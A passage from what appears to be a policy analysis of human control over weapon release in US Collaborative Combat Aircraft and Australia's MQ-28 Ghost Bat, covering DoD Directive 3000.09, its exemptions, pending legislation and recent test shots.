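| Last moment to stop the launch | Second 30, by withholding approval, or second 33 if the system accepts a cancellation | Second 15, by cancelling over a working link |
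| Missile's own radar takes over | About 65 seconds after detection | About 45 seconds after detection |

The pilot who approves each shot has only three seconds to withdraw approval, and may be unable to. But until second 30, the launch will not go ahead if the pilot is out of contact, or too busy or uncertain to approve it. In the pre-approved engagement, the pilot has more than ten minutes to cancel, but for nearly all of that time there is no target to assess. Once the target appears, the pilot has fifteen seconds to notice it, judge it and send an order. If the link is down, the pilot's last chance to stop the shot was before the link failed, and the pilot could not have known that at the time.

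Suppose the "enemy" is really a friendly fighter returning home with a broken identification system. A pilot who has to approve the shot might remember that friendly aircraft are due back along that route, and refuse. In the pre-approved engagement, someone would have had to think of the route in advance and leave it out of the permitted area.

Under both arrangements, the AIM-120 first flies towards the target's expected position, taking corrections over a data link. It then switches on a small radar in its nose, the seeker, and steers itself without further help from the pilot or the CCA. Cutting off the corrections early is a poor way to stop a mistaken shot, because although the missile might miss, its seeker might also find the target unaided or find another aircraft nearby. The Air Force has not said whether a CCA's supervisor could divert or disable a missile in flight, so it is safest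 to treat the launch as the last moment at which a person can stop the attack. The same applies when a crewed fighter fires an AIM-120, except that its pilot has usually decided to shoot only moments before.

### What the parameters leave open

The Air Force has not published how wide a pilot may set the parameters. Its most specific descriptions of consent are four years old and predate the aircraft. DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’* (2022) reported that Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel, then a planner at Air Force headquarters, imagined an airman going through the possible targets and telling the CCA "live, live, die", which would be one decision for each contact. A pilot who sets parameters might also decide on each contact, or might specify a type of aircraft and an area of sky.

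It is also unclear how long a pilot's consent lasts. If a pilot approves an attack on a distant fighter and the CCA needs two minutes to get into range, the fighter could turn for home in that time, or pass so close to a second aircraft that the software confuses the two tracks. An approval that expired after thirty seconds would force the CCA to ask again. One that lasted until the target was destroyed would give the pilot less to do, but the reasons for the approval might no longer hold by the time the CCA fired.

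One consent might also cover several shots. According to Anduril, the operator in the July test tasked the aircraft to "engage" the target, and an engagement can take more than one missile. Fighter pilots sometimes fire two missiles at the same target to improve the odds of a hit, and software could treat a second missile after a miss as part of the same task. The July test involved one missile and one target, so it did not show whether a second shot would need new consent.

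Jobe said in 2022 that some "non-kinetic" tools, a term that usually covers electronic and cyber attacks, could be as harmful as a missile if things went wrong, and would probably need human consent too. The 2026 promise covers "any weapon system", but the Air Force did not say whether that includes jammers.

The answers will depend partly on software that the Air Force has yet to choose. FlightGlobal (2026) reported in February that mission autonomy software will handle targeting and the use of air-to-air weapons, so it will presumably compare each contact with the pilot's limits. Lattice did this work in July, but Hivemind or Sidekick may do it in service. Given the same order, two packages could differ on whether they classify a target at the edge of the permitted area as inside it.

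### How officials' wording has changed

It is unclear whether the baseline is a human in the loop, who has to approve an attack, or on the loop, who does not. DefenseScoop quoted Jobe in November 2022 as saying that, when a CCA had to engage, a human would be "on the loop for the foreseeable future". In the Air Force's transcript of the same briefing, which the service edited "for accuracy, length and clarity", the human is in the loop. The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* also used "in the loop". DefenseScoop may have misheard, or the Air Force may have corrected a slip. In both versions Jobe went on to say "in or on the loop", so he may not have been drawing the distinction.

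Both versions include Kunkel's statement that a person would consent to weapons coming off the aircraft, but they differ again over what consent would look like. Jobe expected someone flying nearby to use a button or a designation on a screen, and in DefenseScoop's version he added "at least early on". The transcript doesn't include those words. In it, he instead says that there are probably "some mission planning aspects" to it. This suggests that officials were already thinking about consent given partly before take-off, which would fit White's "parameters".

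In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, was blunter. "If the human being is in the loop, you will lose," he told a defence forum. He said people could watch what the AI was doing but would lose if they tried to intervene. In a July 2024 interview for Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024), he used more official language. The policy was to have "meaningful human control of the application of force", and the Air Force would keep it. He admitted that this left "a lot of gray space" over how certain anyone must be that a target is a threat, and that civilians are safe, before committing a weapon, and a rule about who gives permission does not settle either question.

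The promises became firmer in 2026. In February, the U.S. Air Force stated in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (2026) that a human retains authority over weapon release "throughout development and testing", which, read literally, did not cover combat. In its July announcement, the Air Force dropped that limit, called human oversight a "foundational principle" of the program and reserved the decision "exclusively" for a human operator. The announcement also included White's remark about parameters. Although the Air Force has become more definite since 2022 that a human decides, it has become less specific about what one decision covers, moving from "a particular track" to parameters that it has not described.

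An equivalent public promise from the Navy or the Marine Corps is hard to find. The Marine Corps has chosen the XQ-58 Valkyrie, with Northrop Grumman's Prism software, for its own uncrewed aircraft program. Breaking Defense's February report on that choice deals with the companies and the aircraft but not with who would authorise a shot. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons applies to all three services, but the Air Force's promise covers only its own program.

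The gap could matter if the services share aircraft. At the 2022 briefing, a reporter said Navy officials had talked of handing one of their CCAs to an Air Force controller. Jobe replied that the Air Force hoped to make this possible, and called it taking "custody" of a CCA, but said the services did not yet have the common messages and commands they would need. If a Navy pilot had pre-approved an engagement before handing over the aircraft, those messages would have to include what the aircraft already had permission to attack and whether that permission was still in force.

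### Whether the promise will last

The Air Force could be sincere in its July promise and still abandon it later. Jobe's version in 2022 covered only the foreseeable future. He said the Air Force did not see a path "right now" to a CCA that fired by itself, fought effectively and respected American values and the law of armed conflict. At the same briefing, Major General Heather Pringle, who ran the Air Force Research Laboratory, spoke of looking for "the next level of autonomy and the next, and the next". The mission software is also designed to be easy to replace. Breaking Defense pointed out in 2024 that Pentagon policy has never required a human in the loop for lethal force, so the Air Force's promise goes further than that policy requires and the service could retreat from it.

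The need for speed would put pressure on commanders to loosen human control. If Kendall was right that a side that waits for human approval will lose, they will want to wait less. Kendall also warned that America's adversaries would be more inclined to relax their constraints as a fight became harder. He was talking about China in particular, but American commanders would probably face the same temptation. They could widen the area, lengthen the time limit or add target types without openly breaking the promise that a human decides to fire.

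Officials can reasonably reply that they have mostly asked for more autonomy in other functions, such as take-off, formation flying and route planning, and that an aircraft that gets better at those is no closer to choosing whom to attack. Pringle was describing research in general and did not mention weapon release. Jobe's objection to a CCA that shoots on its own rested on law and values as well as on the technology's abilities, so better software would not automatically remove it. The Air Force also says that CCAs will operate within the command structures and legal frameworks that govern all its weapons, which gives lawyers and commanders a say in any change.

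This is a good answer to the fear that autonomy will spread from flying to firing by accident. It is weaker against a deliberate decision to widen the parameters, because those same lawyers and commanders could approve one, and the public might not hear of it. The Air Force could better reassure sceptics by publishing the widest parameters a pilot may set and the longest time a consent may last. It may have good reasons to keep these limits secret, since an enemy who knew them could stay just outside them. But unless they are published, outsiders can't tell whether "a human decides" refers to one missile or to fifteen minutes of fighting.

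## What does US policy require of weapons with this much autonomy?

US policy puts no fixed time limit on a supervisor's consent. The most important factor is whether a person picked the target. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which binds the Navy and Marine Corps as well as the Air Force. Two deputy defence secretaries issued its public versions: Ashton Carter the first in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks the current one in January 2023.

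The 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons systems is not much stricter than the original. Garamone (2023) wrote in a department article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the directive's core was unchanged. Breaking Defense reported that it had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

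### Who picks the target

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The definition includes operator-supervised systems, in which a person can stop an attack but doesn't have to start it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

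The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and choose when to fire. The operator has to keep control only over which targets to select. Missiles that find their target after launch, as the AIM-120 can, also count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will see only the selected target.

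The definition of a "specific target group" matters most for CCAs. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as one, but a model of aircraft does not. A pilot who authorises an attack on the four fighters on the screen has therefore selected the targets, but if the pilot authorises an attack on any fighter of a given model, the software selects the target when it finds one.

The directive also covers "non-kinetic" force, so it applies to a CCA that jams radars. The Air Force's promise on weapon release did not make clear whether it covered jamming. The directive does not apply to an unarmed CCA that carries only sensors.

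### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban any class of weapon, and it doesn't require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. In June 2026 a defence official told a reporter that it did, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military used such capabilities.

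The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment in this sense means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A commander might exercise that judgment hours before an attack, by choosing a stretch of sea where only enemy warships are likely to be. The paper also quotes a 2018 US government statement that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level of human judgment can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

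A good argument for this flexibility is that a crew defending a ship against a missile has seconds, while a crew planning a strike may have days, and a single rule would suit one of them badly. But a flexible standard is also easy to meet. Senior officials decide what is appropriate for the most autonomous weapons, while the rest are left to the service that wants the weapon and the ordinary acquisition process.

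The mistaken belief may persist because the directive's categories resemble the popular ones. The Congressional Research Service equates "semi-autonomous" with "in the loop". The directive doesn't require a service to keep a person in the loop in this sense, but it gives the service an incentive, since doing so can avoid the senior review. The official may also have been describing how the military has worked in practice.

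### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon system normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding.

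Before development, the officials have to verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to people and things other than the target, and that the weapon will complete attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't complete an attack within that time and area must stop or ask the operator for further input, and when the radio link is down it can only stop. Before fielding, the officials need test results and evidence that operators understand the weapon's limits.

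Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which would probably include jamming a radar.

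The last three exemptions apply only when the target is "materiel", which broadly means equipment. All four kinds of weapon must still meet the directive's other requirements, including those on human judgment and testing.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", but the testing requirements still apply. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

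### Where a CCA would fall

The same CCA could fall into different categories depending on what its supervisor approves. The table shows how the directive's definitions apply to each arrangement, assuming the aircraft has no other mode.

| Arrangement | Example | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot-by-shot approval | The pilot approves one missile at one tracked fighter | Semi-autonomous | No |
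| Pre-approved engagement, named targets | The pilot marks four fighters, and the CCA chooses when to fire | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Pre-approved engagement, target type in an area | The CCA may attack any radar of one model inside a box for fifteen minutes | Autonomous | Yes |
| Veto supervision, attacking | The CCA fires at a fighter it has chosen unless the pilot cancels | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
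| Veto supervision, defending a crewed tanker | The CCA fires at an incoming missile unless the pilot cancels | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably not |

Only some pre-approved engagements therefore require senior review. It is required when the supervisor describes targets instead of naming specific ones, however small the area or short the time limit. A pilot might authorise attacks on one model of fighter in a five-kilometre box for one minute, having just checked that no friendly aircraft are there, and the CCA would still be an autonomous weapon. If the pilot had named a particular flight of fighters two hours earlier, it would be semi-autonomous, although much could have changed since. The categories depend on who selected the target and are a poor guide to how likely a mistake is.

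Named targets can also turn into described ones during a mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The problem would be worse with fighters, which can scatter much faster. If a CCA loses track of four marked fighters and later finds two of the same model, it can't safely treat them as the same aircraft just because the model matches.

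The definitions may also overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets by itself, but semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. A CCA whose software could choose targets, but whose pilots have orders to approve every shot, arguably meets both. Just Security describes a similar case involving Anduril's Altius drones. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still made the final decision on each target.

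The directive partly addresses this problem. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior review unless an exemption covers it, and commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that goes beyond the exemptions without specific approval. So a squadron could not lawfully decide on its own to let a semi-autonomous CCA hunt for a type of target, even if that required only a change of settings. It is less clear what happens if the software has the capability but no one intends to use it. Reviewers would have to decide whether an unused capability counts as a mode.

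Whether the CCA needs senior review therefore depends on what General White's phrase "pilot-defined parameters" covers. It needs review if the pilot can define a target type and an area, but not if the pilot always names the specific target.

### When a CCA defends itself

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles seems to fit a CCA that shoots at an incoming missile. The missile is equipment, the CCA is an uncrewed vehicle on operations, and a pilot who can cancel the shot could make the system operator-supervised. The Air Force could then field this veto supervision without senior review, though its promise on weapon release would still seem to rule it out.

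The exemption applies only if the weapon is operator-supervised, which the Department of Defense defines as designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. A ten-second countdown might meet that definition if the pilot is watching the right screen. A CCA designed to keep firing in self-defence after losing its link would have difficulty meeting it, because nobody could intervene.

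The exemption is harder to apply when the CCA shoots at whatever launched the missile. If that was a crewed fighter, lawyers would have to decide whether an aircraft with a person inside is a "materiel target". The directive relies on the department's dictionary to define materiel and doesn't discuss such cases. The same question arises for an air-defence radar with a crew beside it.

The policy also leaves unclear how early defence may begin. The exemption for crewed vehicles and bases covers only "time-critical or saturation attacks", but the one for uncrewed vehicles doesn't mention either condition. A CCA in defended airspace is within reach of many weapons that haven't yet fired at it, so someone could argue that destroying a nearby radar before it guides a missile counts as defending the CCA. On that reading, many attacks could avoid the review. A stricter reading, limited to weapons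 already attacking the aircraft, fits the word "defending" better, but the exemption doesn't require it.

### Testing, including after an update

The directive's testing requirements apply to every CCA that carries weapons, whether or not it needs senior review. Testers must show that the aircraft works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment.

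These duties continue after the initial operational tests. Testers must check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and must identify any new operating states (conditions the system can be in). Each new state needs further testing, and a change in how the system moves between states may require testers to evaluate the whole system again. A new version of a CCA's mission software could require any of these steps.

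The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can reprogram AI systems quickly. This fits Colonel Jensen's hope for overnight fixes, but he would still need to test them, and automated simulation could run only some of the tests in one night.

A service must resubmit an approved autonomous weapon for senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one also requires senior review, unless an exemption applies. If the Air Force bought CCAs that need approval for each shot and later installed software that hunts for a type of target, the new version would need senior approval even if the aircraft itself had not changed.

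### Has any CCA gone through senior review?

There is no public record of a CCA going through senior review, but this is weak evidence that none has, because the Pentagon rarely discusses such reviews. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. By 2023 officials would no longer discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). One official said the process had started but the details were "not unclassified". In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

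Under the directive, formal development begins at a set milestone in major programs and after the preliminary design review in others. The FQ-42 and FQ-44 have presumably passed that point, since the Air Force ordered both into production in June 2026. There should therefore be a record that senior officials approved them, that the deputy secretary waived the review, or that the program found them exempt. An exemption seems most likely, because the Air Force's promise fits a semi-autonomous weapon.

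The decision on fielding is probably still to come. The Department of Defense does not count tests, exercises and experiments as fielding, so the Experimental Operations Unit can fly the aircraft before that decision is made. If the Air Force published its findings on exemption, outsiders would learn whether the program intends the CCA to engage types of target, but not the size of the area or how long a consent lasts. An enemy would learn less from those findings than from the limits themselves.

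### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. As of early December there was no sign of a published update, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or issued a version it has not released. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain why it was made, so the committees may know more than the public.

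The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), could lead to a looser directive or a stricter one. The memorandum tells national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A CCA that attacks a type of target under radio silence would struggle to meet a strict reading of that definition, since nobody could monitor or correct it.

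A week later, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians (Gallego, 2026). He warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident to get an ally to restrict American use of its bases or airspace. This is a serious concern for CCAs, which may depend on allied bases.

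Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. But even a reliable CCA could attack the wrong radars if the target description it was given was too broad. Horowitz still thought Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions on force into law.

### Should the definition cover the software?

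The directive has also prompted a dispute over what counts as a weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people apply the directive to the drone or missile, although the decision to strike increasingly lies in the software that commands it. They would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it runs inside a munition or directs a whole force.

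For a single CCA the change might be modest, since the aircraft's own algorithms already matter under the directive. It would matter more when the software is outside the aircraft. Suppose a battle-management program on the ground chooses a target and sends it to a CCA, which attacks as instructed. The combination should already count as autonomous, because the directive defines an operator as a person and no person selected the target. But reviewers who examined each part separately could miss this. They might call the aircraft semi-autonomous because it attacks only targets sent to it, and they might not consider the program a weapon.

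Just Security argues for a narrower update that would keep the current definitions but clarify how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined and where AI agents that plan or recommend attacks fit in. Both proposals would make the Pentagon address software outside the weapon.

The CSIS proposal's weakness is its breadth. Bondar and Mande would cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which might include a program that only plans fuel deliveries for a strike. They also want the military to move faster, but a wider definition could send many more systems to the same few reviewers. For CCAs, clarifying what counts as a target group would probably do more good in the short term, since pilots could face the scattered-formation problem on an ordinary patrol. The wider definition will become more important if software outside the aircraft starts choosing the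 CCAs' targets.

### What Congress may add

Congress has so far required reports on autonomous weapons but has not put the senior review into law. Besides giving notice of changes and waivers, the Pentagon must report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Members of the defence committees may therefore know whether a CCA has been through the review.

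The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, finished on 10 June, would go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would make the review a legal requirement, set up a repository for failures and near misses, and require records of how systems select targets. It also encourages the Pentagon to use autonomy as much as it can.

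Much of the draft follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would require review of AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so a CCA's mission software could need a review even if a pilot approved every shot. Each approval would last three years. The bill is looser than the directive on weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. It would keep their exemption from the review and also exempt them from its general requirements on oversight and testing. It would still forbid lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

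The committee also incorporated substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The bill would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the military fields it. Testers would have to try to jam and deceive the weapon, and retest it after any significant software update. The bill also calls for manual control when an enemy jams or spoofs the system. That would be a problem for the YFQ-44A, which Anduril did not design for remote piloting, but the requirement applies only "when appropriate given system design", which could exempt the aircraft.

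More testing would require more staff. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate draft would give the Pentagon testing director's office more work, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office by two-thirds.

None of these measures appeared to be law by early December 2026. The House had taken up its own defence bill and adopted amendments by voice vote, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, but there was no sign of a final act. Both chambers must agree on one text, and either could drop or weaken the Senate committee's provisions.

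The Pentagon also wants Congress to authorise a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials plan to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and have it working at a basic level by 1 October. It is unclear whether the command would have any authority over CCAs.

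## What does Australia specify for the MQ-28 Ghost Bat?

Australia's published policy on military AI applies human control throughout a weapon's life, from the decision to buy it to the evaluation after its use. Unlike the US directive, it does not classify weapons by who selects the target. In the two weapon releases that Boeing has described from the MQ-28 Ghost Bat trials, a person authorised the attack and the aircraft then carried it out.

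### The aircraft and the fleet

Boeing Defence Australia designed the Ghost Bat and builds it for the Royal Australian Air Force. Ground crews can swap the entire nose to change the sensors. Boeing has tried an infrared seeker, an electronic warfare payload and several others it won't discuss.

The Ghost Bat was still a test aircraft in late 2026. *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026) reported that the air force was testing eight early Block 1 aircraft and that the first of three improved Block 2s would fly soon. In December 2025 the government announced about A$1.4 billion for the program, including six more Block 2s and a Block 3, which *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (Australian Department of Defence, 2025) calls a prototype. Arthur wrote that the orders should give Australia ten operational aircraft by 2028. That figure seems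 to include the prototype, since there would be only nine Block 2s.

The Block 3 will have an internal bay for one missile the size of an AIM-120 or two small bombs. Boeing also plans larger wings, according to *Boeing Unveils New Capabilities for MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (D'Urso, 2026). Because the bay holds only one missile, the aircraft can't fire a second under an earlier human approval, a possibility that the US tests left open. If it carries two bombs, it could still drop the second under the same approval as the first.

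Australia wants a Ghost Bat to cost a tenth as much as a crewed combat aircraft, and Boeing says it can meet that target. US officials expect their own CCAs to cost a third as much as a crewed combat aircraft.

### Why put the supervisor in an E-7A?

The E-7A Wedgetail is a converted Boeing 737 airliner with a long-range radar on its back. Operators at consoles in the cabin track aircraft and direct friendly fighters. An operator supervising a drone from the cabin doesn't also have to fly, has room for bigger screens than a fighter cockpit allows, and can hand other work to colleagues. The operator can also compare the drone's reports with the E-7A's own radar picture.

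Controlling the drones from an airliner has drawbacks. The airliner has to stay well back from enemy fighters, so the operator's orders may have to travel a long way over a radio link that an enemy can jam. The operator may also be managing several other aircraft. If the drones are protecting the E-7A, the operator's own life may depend on a quick shot, which gives the operator a strong reason to approve one.

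According to Boeing (2025), one operator aboard an E-7A took control of two Ghost Bats in flight during a 2025 test by Boeing and the air force over the Woomera range in South Australia. A third, digital aircraft also took part. The drones practised flying ahead of crewed aircraft to protect them, in a mission against an airborne target. The target may not have been real, since The Aviationist's *RAAF MQ-28A Ghost Bat Teams Up with E-7A Wedgetail AEW&C Aircraft* (2025) described it as simulated.

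Glen Ferguson, who runs the MQ-28 program at Boeing, said at the Singapore Airshow that two Ghost Bats and an E-7A had covered the "find, fix, track, target" part of an attack. He was probably referring to this trial, but he did not say how the drones and the E-7A had divided those steps.

The Australian trial showed that one person could direct a small group of drones on a planned mission, while F-22 pilots in the US tests directed only one each. But Boeing gave no figures for the operator's workload or the number of orders and errors. Directing a group while also managing fighters in a battle would be much harder.

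The E-7A is only one of the options for controlling the Ghost Bat. Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan, the air force's head of capability, told a parliamentary inquiry that people can control it from a ground station or from another aircraft. He called it "semi-autonomous" and said "we always have a person in control of it", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*. Like the US Air Force's similar promise, his statement could mean that a person has a working link to the aircraft, or only that a person is responsible for it in the chain of command.

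### The missile shot of December 2025

On 8 December 2025, a Ghost Bat destroyed a Phoenix, a jet-powered target drone, with an AIM-120 missile over Woomera. Boeing (2025) gave the fullest account of each participant's role. The Ghost Bat, an E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter took off from separate places. An operator aboard the E-7A then took "custodianship" of the Ghost Bat, which meant looking after its safety and overseeing the engagement.

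The Super Hornet flew in formation with the Ghost Bat. Once the fighter had identified and tracked the target, the Super Hornet, Ghost Bat and E-7A shared the data. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A for that specific shot, and fired.

The split could catch mistakes, since an E-7A operator might correct a Super Hornet crew that had misread a contact. But if the E-7A's own radar can't detect the target clearly, its crew may be approving a track they know only from the fighter, with little independent information to check it against. Boeing did not say whether the E-7A had its own view of the target, or whether the drone's custodian or someone more senior aboard gave the authorisation.

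The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirmed the missile, the target and the E-7A's involvement, but neither its account nor the ministers' announcement mentioned who authorised the shot. The public evidence on who authorised it therefore comes from the manufacturer.

Boeing's claim that the shot showed "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities" overstates the result, because the Super Hornet identified and tracked the target. Ferguson was more careful, telling the airshow that the December shot covered the "engage-assess" part of an attack and that Boeing had deliberately shown crewed and uncrewed aircraft carrying out the whole attack together. The two trials together may have covered every step, but Boeing has not described a flight in which a Ghost Bat found, identified and destroyed a target by itself.

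The December shot still tested human control more fully than the US missile shots at digital targets, because there was a real aircraft to identify. The War Zone's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* noted that the drone in photographs of the trial lacked the infrared sensor seen on other Ghost Bats, which fits Boeing's account that the Super Hornet supplied the sensor coverage.

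### Trials in 2026

In mid-2026 a Ghost Bat joined Valiant Shield, a US-led exercise in the Pacific. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* that it flew with an F-15EX fighter and took part in a trial of refuelling at an improvised forward site as part of the US Experimental Operations Unit's work. Boeing called it the first CCA to deploy to a multinational joint exercise. The flight with the F-15EX does not in itself show that the fighter's crew was directing the drone.

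Boeing has also dropped a bomb from a Ghost Bat for the first time. Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) reported on 1 December that the aircraft flew autonomously and manoeuvred to a release position that reduced its exposure to simulated threats. A Boeing operator at a ground control station then authorised the attack, and the drone released a GBU-39/B small guided bomb against a designated target.

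| | E-7A trial, 2025 | Missile shot, December 2025 | Bomb drop, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | One operator in an E-7A | An operator in an E-7A | A Boeing operator on the ground |
| Ghost Bats | Two real, one digital | One | One |
| Target | Airborne, possibly simulated | Phoenix target drone | Designated ground target |
| Source of identification | Not stated | F/A-18F | Not stated |
| Source of authorisation | No launch reported | E-7A | The Boeing operator |
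| The drone's part | Flew ahead of crewed aircraft | Took position and fired | Took position and released |

A company employee can authorise a bomb drop on a test range, but presumably not in a war, so the test is weak evidence of which officer would have that authority in service.

### The "system of control"

Australia described its general approach in a 2019 working paper for the UN expert talks on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) quotes the paper's description of a "system of control" that "incrementally builds upon itself" from design and development to training and use. A year earlier, Australia had told the talks that a ban would be premature and that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility" (Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*).

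*Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (Sanders, 2024) describes nine stages in the system. They begin with the government's strategic priorities and include testing, legal review, rules of engagement and evaluation after use, which feeds lessons back to the earlier stages. Lauren Sanders, a researcher and former Australian Army legal officer, compares the system to the controls on a rifle. Before a soldier fires a rifle, the government has decided to buy it, testers have checked it, instructors have taught the soldier its limits, and commanders have restricted when the soldier may shoot.

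Before an E-7A operator has to decide whether a Ghost Bat should fire, other people have settled much of what that decision depends on. Testers might measure how often the software confuses two types of fighter, and lawyers might then approve it only for use over open sea. Commanders might narrow that to one area and one type of target.

There is a good case for this, because an operator with a few seconds to decide can't discover that the software was badly tested, and earlier controls can rule out situations that the machine handles poorly. Sanders gives the example of proportionality, the legal duty to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage. If a weapon can't make that assessment adequately, its programmers or commanders can block it from strikes that require it.

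But the same reasoning makes the last human decision optional. According to Sanders, the approach reflects the idea that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control when a weapon takes effect. With suitable design and limits, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. The system of control is therefore compatible with both the December shot and a Ghost Bat that hunts for targets by itself.

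Others at the UN talks wanted a firmer minimum. A working paper published by the United Nations (2019) treats human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon as "absolute minimum requirements", and warns that even timely intervention is "no panacea". It argues that autonomous weapons are always somewhat unpredictable because they react to their surroundings, and that limits on task, time and area can only partly reduce this. Such unpredictability is a serious problem for an approach that relies on decisions made before take-off.

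Sanders supports the system of control but sees two weaknesses. The system largely describes what a modern military already does, so officials could adopt it without doing anything new about autonomy. It could also divide responsibility among so many people that each assumes someone else is ensuring legal compliance. If a Ghost Bat shot down an airliner, the testers could point to the commander's orders, the commander to the legal approval, and the lawyers to the test results.

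### Weapon reviews and their secrecy

Legal review is the stage with the clearest legal basis. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires Australia to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, the defence department told a parliamentary inquiry that it reviews new and "materially modified" weapons before acquiring them and before using them in operations, and that it will not deploy a weapon it cannot use lawfully.

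Whether a change to a CCA requires a new review depends on what counts as a material modification. A new missile would probably qualify, and an update to how the software recognises enemy fighters arguably should too. Under the department's 2026 AI policy, staff are to seek early legal advice on whether a weapon containing AI needs a review and at which stages, but no particular software change automatically triggers one.

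An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, proposes a review of AI that advises on targets whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the model. For the Ghost Bat, a full review after every minor update would be excessive, but it seems reasonable after any change to target recognition or weapon release.

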